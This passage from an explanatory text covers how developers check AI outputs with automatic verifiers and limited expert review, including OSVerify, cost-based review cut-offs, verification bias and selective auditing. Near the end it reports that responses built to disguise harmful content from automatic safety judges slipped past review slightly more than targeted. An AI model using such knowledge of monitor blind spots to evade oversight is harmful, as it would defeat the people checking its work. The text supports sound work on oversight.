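3. If at least k valid analyses give the lowest score that any analysis gave, that score becomes the label.
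4. If no analysis contains a confirmed issue, the label is 1.
5. Any other proof goes to an expert, or the researchers discard it.

This procedure replaced human labelling entirely in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with experts' judgments in quality checks.

The procedure uses much more compute than a single verdict. With n = 16 and m = 4, checking a proof requires generating 16 texts if no analysis reports an issue and 80 if every analysis does. This can still be far cheaper than hiring an expert. At the prices assumed earlier, 2.5 hours of expert time cost as much as 125 GPU-hours.

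As with the stacked verifiers described earlier, repetition doesn't help with errors the verifier never detects. Proofs with such errors get the label 1, and the next verifier learns to classify them as correct.

The scores are also not probabilities. The reward is a form of absolute error, so the score with the highest expected reward is the median of the plausible scores. A proof with a 60% chance of deserving a 1 and a proof with a 95% chance should therefore both get a 1. Calibrating the scores still requires a small random sample of expert labels, because the automatic labels miss the same errors the verifier misses and leave out the proofs on which the analyses conflict.

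A similar division of labour can find errors that ordinary checks miss. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, describes OSVerify, a system in which one agent points out possible errors in a proof and another tries to confirm them. In a number theory paper, 12 rounds of review with Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra found no error, but OSVerify found one while running on the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Liu helped develop the system and reports selected examples, which don't show how often it raises false alarms. Still, they suggest that a developer can sometimes get a better verifier by organising the checking differently instead of paying for a newer model.

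## Choosing outputs for expert review

To turn a score into a decision, a developer can compare two costs. Let v be the probability that an output is correct, L the cost of an uncaught error and c the cost of a review. An expert should read the output if

(1 − v)·L > c, or equivalently v < 1 − c/L

If an uncaught error costs $1,000 and a review costs $50, the cut-off is 0.95. An output with v = 0.90 has an expected loss of $100 if nobody reviews it, twice the cost of a review. If experts catch only half of the errors in the outputs they review, each review prevents half as much expected loss, and the cut-off falls to 0.90.

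This rule needs calibrated scores because its cut-off is calculated from the costs alone. In the earlier Platt scaling example, a raw score of 0.95 from the next-token verifier corresponded to only a 79% chance that the answer was correct. The rule would not send such an answer for review, even though skipping the review costs $210 on average.

Often the number of reviews is fixed instead. Experts then read the lowest-scored outputs first and stop when their time runs out, which requires only a good ranking. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* describes the result with a *risk–coverage curve*, which plots the error rate among unread outputs against the share left unread. In the first section's table of ten outputs, leaving the top three unread lets no errors through, leaving the top five lets one through, and leaving the top seven lets two through. Halving every score doesn't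 change the curve, because the ranking stays the same.

Ranking outputs by their probability of being correct is not enough if errors differ in cost or reviews differ in length. The expert should start with the outputs that have the highest expected loss per hour of review. Suppose output A has a 90% chance of being correct, an error in it would cost $10,000, and it takes two hours to read. Output B has a 60% chance of being correct, an error would cost $1,000, and it takes one hour. Reading A prevents $500 of expected loss per hour and reading B prevents $400, so the expert should read A first. If the verifier overestimated A's chance at 95%, the expert would read B first, even though the verifier still rightly ranked A as more likely to be correct.

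If the developer can also discard an output unread, there is a third cost to compare. Discarding a correct output loses its value G, so the expected cost is v·G. Review is the cheapest choice only if

c/G < v < 1 − c/L

With G = $200 and the earlier costs, experts read outputs scored between 0.25 and 0.95. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) proves that this kind of rule, with two cut-offs, is optimal for a calibrated verifier. The saving depends on how often the scores are close to 0 or 1, which the paper calls *sharpness*.

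Their experiments used a version that adjusts both cut-offs as it goes and doesn't assume calibration. On Sudoku puzzles, checking every step with a reliable but resource-intensive check solved 44.2% of puzzles with 5.32 checks per puzzle, while the selective rule solved 43.1% with 2.87. On the hardest MATH problems, the lightweight scores were less decisive, and the rule reached 60% accuracy with 2 resource-intensive checks per problem, compared with 63.5% with 2.8.

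### Rare errors and rare successes

When most outputs are correct, experts usually read the ones the verifier rejects, and the rest go into use unread. When most outputs are wrong, as with attempts at open research problems, experts read the ones the verifier accepts, and nobody looks at the rest. If the verifier accepts a wrong output, the error therefore goes into use unread in the first case, but an expert can catch it in the second. If it rejects a correct output, an expert can recover it in the first case, but nobody sees it in the second.

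| | Errors are rare | Valid outputs are rare |
|---|---|---|
| Experts read | rejected outputs | accepted outputs |
| Verifier accepts a wrong output | the error goes into use | one wasted review |
| Verifier rejects a correct output | one wasted review | the success is lost |

A developer trying to catch rare errors should therefore make the verifier strict and accept false alarms. If correct outputs are the rare ones, the developer should first limit how many of them the verifier rejects, then remove as many wrong outputs as possible.

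The second case can involve a lot of reading. Google DeepMind's mathematical system Aletheia attempted 700 problems posed by Paul Erdős that a database listed as open, and its built-in verifier passed 212 responses. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind's research AI occasionally solves what humans can't*, 137 of the 200 answers that people could clearly grade were fundamentally wrong. The other 63 were mathematically correct, but only 13 of those answered the question Erdős had asked, so people graded about 15 answers for each useful one.

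### Limiting false rejections

Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, design a verifier for finding rare successes. They put a cap on the *false negative rate* (FNR), the share of valid solutions that the verifier rejects, which equals 1 − TPR. Under that cap, they maximise the TNR. If a share p of candidates is valid and experts read everything the verifier accepts, then

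reviews per valid solution found = 1 + (1 − p)(1 − TNR) / [p(1 − FNR)]

For example, suppose 50 of 1,000 candidates are valid, so p = 0.05. With an FNR of 0.05 and a TNR of 0.384, the verifier keeps 47.5 of the valid candidates on average and lets through 585.2 of the 950 invalid ones. Experts then read 632.7 candidates, or 13.3 for each valid one. Raising the TNR to 0.896 reduces that ratio to 3.1.

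The obvious way to build such a verifier is to ask a model for many verdicts on the whole solution and reject it if enough of them are negative. More verdicts hardly help beyond a few dozen. With the false negative rate capped at 5%, going from 16 to 64 verdicts lowered the true negative rate from 41.4% to 39.7% on a set of competition problems.

Nie and colleagues use OSVerify, the system mentioned earlier, which searches for specific errors instead:

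1. A model splits the solution into two parts, and splits each part again unless it is too small to divide. With the whole solution included, this gives up to seven texts.
2. An *error proposer* examines each text, with the problem and the full solution in view, and lists possible errors.
3. An *error validator* takes one proposed error at a time and classifies it as not real, minor or substantial. It repeats this 16 times.
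4. The solution's rejection score is the highest share of "substantial" votes that any of its proposed errors received. OSVerify rejects the solution if this score reaches a chosen threshold.

The design relies on errors being easier to confirm than to find. On research problems, the same model had an AUROC of 0.68 when judging whole solutions and 0.90 when judging proposed errors. The two figures come from different tasks, and another model labeled the proposed errors, so the comparison is only suggestive.

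One confirmed error is enough to reject a solution, so false alarms add up, as they did with the eight proof reviews described earlier. The validator therefore has to be very precise, and Nie and colleagues trained it for this with reinforcement learning on 1,687 proposed errors. Every proposed error in a valid solution counted as not substantial. A proposed error in an invalid solution counted as substantial if an untrained validator with access to the reference answer confirmed it in at least three of five attempts.

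They tested the system on Putnam100, which has 108 solutions to problems from an undergraduate competition, and on FirstProof-Eval, which has 94 solutions to research problems. They used a fairly weak model, gpt-oss-120b, to simulate problems that are beyond a verifier's ability. The table gives the TNR with the FNR capped at 5%. The numbers of reviews are calculated assuming that one candidate in 20 is valid.

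| Method | TNR, Putnam100 | Reviews per valid solution | TNR, FirstProof-Eval | Reviews per valid solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No verifier | 0% | 20 | 0% | 20 |
| 16 votes on the whole solution | 38.4% | 13.3 | 35.9% | 13.8 |
| OSVerify | 70.4% | 6.9 | 58.0% | 9.4 |
| OSVerify, trained validator | 89.6% | 3.1 | 62.3% | 8.5 |

The large gain on Putnam100 after training calls for caution, because all 50 valid solutions in that set are official ones and language models wrote all 58 invalid ones. A validator trained partly on other Putnam solutions may have learned to trust the official style. On FirstProof-Eval, which mixes human and model-written solutions and wasn't used in training, the gain was only 4.3 percentage points. On Hard2Verify, where models wrote every solution, the TNR fell from 84.7% to 83.2%. Nie and colleagues attribute this to the proposer, since the validator can't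 confirm an error that the proposer missed.

The sets are also small, so a 5% cap allows only two false rejections among Putnam100's 50 valid solutions and one among FirstProof-Eval's 35. The researchers chose the thresholds in the table using the same solutions they measured performance on, which a developer with new candidates can't do.

In a separate test that was closer to real use, Nie and colleagues set the threshold on 100 other valid Putnam solutions, strictly enough to be 90% confident that the FNR was at most 5%. OSVerify, without the trained validator, then rejected 45 of the 58 invalid solutions (77.6%) and 2 of the 50 valid ones. Two false rejections in 50 are compatible with a true FNR from about 0.5% to 14%. Voting on whole solutions rejected nothing, because at least two of the 100 valid solutions had received 16 negative verdicts out of 16, so even a unanimous negative vote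 was not strong enough evidence for rejection.

### Use on research papers

With frontier models in place of gpt-oss-120b, OSVerify found nontrivial mistakes in all 11 of the OpenAI preprints that Nie and colleagues gave it. Experts confirmed the mistakes, and the papers' main conclusions still held after corrections. Finding such mistakes is useful in a referee, but whether a filter should reject these papers depends on what counts as valid. If the developer wants to keep every paper whose main result is true, rejecting all 11 would be the kind of error that the cap is meant to prevent. The validator's instructions therefore need to specify which gaps are minor for the developer's purpose.

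The researchers also combined OSVerify with a system that writes proofs. The combined system proved three open statements in relative Langlands duality, a theory that connects number theory with geometry. OSVerify passed the final proofs, and experts later confirmed them. The combined system also reproduced the Manin constant conjecture, the main result of the number theory paper mentioned earlier.

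Liu describes a case in which repeated checking mattered. GPT-6 Pro drafted a proof of a conjecture Kamnitzer posed in 2022. OSVerify found a major error in it that an earlier AI review had missed. GPT-6 Pro repaired the proof, and three more AI reviews found nothing wrong, but OSVerify then found another error that broke the proof.

Like Liu's earlier example, these cases don't show how often OSVerify raises false alarms, so its FNR on research papers is unknown.

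### Confident mistakes that never get a label

Reviewing only selected outputs also distorts the data developers use to check the verifier. If experts read only what the verifier rejects, every error in the labelled data is one that the verifier caught. The verifier then appears to reject every error (a TNR of 100%), however many it accepts. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) identify this as *verification bias*, a problem that medical statisticians described in 1983.

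Suppose a verifier rejects 200 of 1,000 outputs, and that 80 of the rejected outputs and 40 of the accepted ones are wrong. If experts read only the rejected outputs, they find 80 errors and have no evidence of the other 40.

To fix this, experts also read a random 10% of the accepted outputs. These 80 outputs contain four errors on average. Each had a one in ten chance of selection, so it stands for ten outputs and gets a weight of 10. Rejected outputs were certain to be read, so each gets a weight of 1. The weighted number of errors is

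80 × 1 + 4 × 10 = 120

| | Rejected outputs only | With random sample, unweighted | With random sample, weighted | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors counted | 80 | 84 | 120 | 120 |
| Estimated base accuracy | 60% | 70% | 88% | 88% |
| Estimated TNR | 100% | 95% | 67% | 67% |

The random sample helps little without the weights, because most labels still come from rejected outputs. A developer who refits the map from score to probability needs the same weights for the fit to reflect all outputs.

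The correction is right on average but noisy. The number of errors in the sample of 80 has a standard deviation of about 1.9, so the estimate of 40 errors among accepted outputs has a standard deviation of about 19. Random reviews also find fewer errors, four in this case, whereas 80 reviews of rejected outputs would have found 32.

When experts read only accepted outputs, they never label the valid outputs that the verifier rejected. Sampling is much less efficient for finding these. In the earlier example with 50 valid solutions among 1,000 and a TNR of 0.896, the verifier rejects about 854 candidates, of which 2.5 are valid, so experts would have to read about 340 rejected candidates to find one valid solution. This is a good reason to measure the FNR on solutions already known to be valid, as Nie and colleagues did. But the result applies to new candidates only if the verifier rejects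 valid solutions among them at the same rate.

To estimate a policy's accuracy, Choi and colleagues group outputs by confidence, sample at random within each group, and weight each group's accuracy by its size. The estimate is unbiased even if the confidence is badly calibrated, because confidence only determines the groups.

One test grouped GPT-5.5's answers to MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by confidence and used 200 labels at a time. The typical error was 2.46 percentage points when each group's share of the labels matched its share of the answers, and 4.56 when every group got the same number of labels. Most answers had similar confidence, so equal allocation put many labels in tiny groups. By the usual formula, 200 answers drawn at random without grouping would give an error of about 2.8 points, so grouping with proportional allocation helped only modestly.

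### Dividing a budget between the verifier and experts

Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, work out how many outputs experts should label if the aim is to estimate average quality as precisely as possible for a given budget. A cheap rater, such as a verifier, scores every output, and an expensive rater labels some of them. For base accuracy, each output contributes

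v + (z − v)·s/π

to the average. Here v is the verifier's score, z is 1 if the expert finds the output correct and 0 if not, s is 1 if the expert reads it and 0 if not, and π is the probability that the expert reads it. The average of s/π is 1, so v cancels out on average and z remains. The estimate is therefore unbiased even if the verifier is poor, provided that every output has some chance of review.

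The best π is proportional to the verifier's typical error on such outputs, up to a maximum of 1. For a calibrated score v, that error is √(v(1 − v)), which is highest at v = 0.5. The most useful outputs to review for estimating accuracy therefore differ from the most useful ones for catching errors. An output scored 0.02 is almost certainly wrong, so an expert looking for errors should read it early, but the expert's label would add little to the estimate of accuracy.

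The better verifier in the first section's screening example had a TPR of 0.95 and a TNR of 0.80 on outputs that were 90% correct. After calibration, it would give accepted outputs a score of 0.977 and rejected ones 0.36. If a verdict costs one hundredth as much as an expert label, Angelopoulos and colleagues' formulas give the following results.

| Method | Accepted outputs that experts read | Rejected outputs that experts read | Cost for the same precision |
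|---|---|---|---|
| Expert labels only | no verifier | no verifier | 100% |
| Verifier, same π for all outputs | 10.8% | 10.8% | 64% |
| Verifier, best π for each group | 7.3% | 23.5% | 50% |

With the weaker verifier from that example, whose TNR was 0.17, even the best choice of π would save only about 1%.

In one experiment, Angelopoulos and colleagues estimated how often people would prefer GPT-4 to Claude 2.1, with a panel of ten Gemini verdicts serving as the expensive rater. Their method needed about 40% of the usual budget to reach a typical error of 0.05 when its settings had been learned from comparisons between other chatbots. It saved less when it had to use its first 200 expensive labels to learn those settings. Varying the rate π between outputs often added little to a single well-chosen rate, because the cheap rater estimated its own uncertainty poorly. A developer starting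 with no labels could therefore begin with one rate for all outputs.

The number of expert labels needed also depends on how the developer uses them. The correction from Lee and colleagues, described in the first section, uses expert labels only to estimate the verifier's TPR and TNR. Choi and colleagues compared this correction with labelling random outputs without a verifier. Even under ideal conditions, the correction needed fewer expert labels for only 6 of 56 pairs of policy and verifier on MMLU-Pro, and for none on a set of questions with images. By their formula, using the correction with the better verifier in the screening example would take about 10% more labels than using no verifier. Angelopoulos and colleagues' method can halve the cost with the same verifier because it also uses each expert label directly in the final estimate.

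### Moving the cut-off as labels arrive

A developer who reviews outputs continuously can use the reviewers' labels both to catch errors and to adjust the cut-off, as long as some of the outputs are chosen for review at random.

Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, aim to keep the share of errors that escape review at a target α. Their simplest method sends every output below the cut-off to an expert, and each of the others with probability γ. Only errors move the cut-off:

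- an error below the cut-off lowers it by η·α
- an error found in a random check raises it by η·(1 − γ − α)/γ

The parameter η sets the step size. With α = 0.10, γ = 0.05 and η = 0.01, each error below the cut-off lowers the cut-off by 0.001, and each error found in a random check raises it by 0.17. The upward step is larger because each error found in a random check represents 20 errors above the cut-off. The upward and downward steps balance when 10% of errors escape review.

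The method controls the error rate without requiring calibrated scores, even if the policy changes or reacts to past reviews. Better scores reduce the number of reviews, so Gibbs and colleagues also refit the scores as labels arrive. This reduced the number further in most of their experiments.

The guarantee becomes useful only after many errors. If n is the expected number of errors, the share that escapes differs from α by at most

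(1/η + 1/γ) / n

With the settings above, the margin is 12 percentage points after 1,000 errors and 1.2 points after 10,000. A policy that is right 97% of the time would need to produce about 333,000 outputs to make 10,000 errors. For rare errors, the researchers offer a version that limits unread errors as a share of all outputs. Its margin shrinks as the number of outputs grows, reaching 1.2 points after 10,000 outputs.

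One of their tests used 7,040 responses to harmful requests. People had judged about 30% of the responses unsafe. GPT-5.4 judged each response eight times, and the score was the share of those verdicts that were "safe". All three of their methods kept the share of unsafe responses that escaped review close to the target. On a second set of 1,361 responses, which included attempts to disguise harmful content from automatic judges, the share slightly exceeded the target for two of the three methods.

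The guarantee also assumes that experts catch every error in the outputs they read. If the target is 10% but experts miss a fifth of the errors in what they read, 28% of all errors get through. This total is the 10% in outputs that nobody reads plus a fifth of the other 90%.
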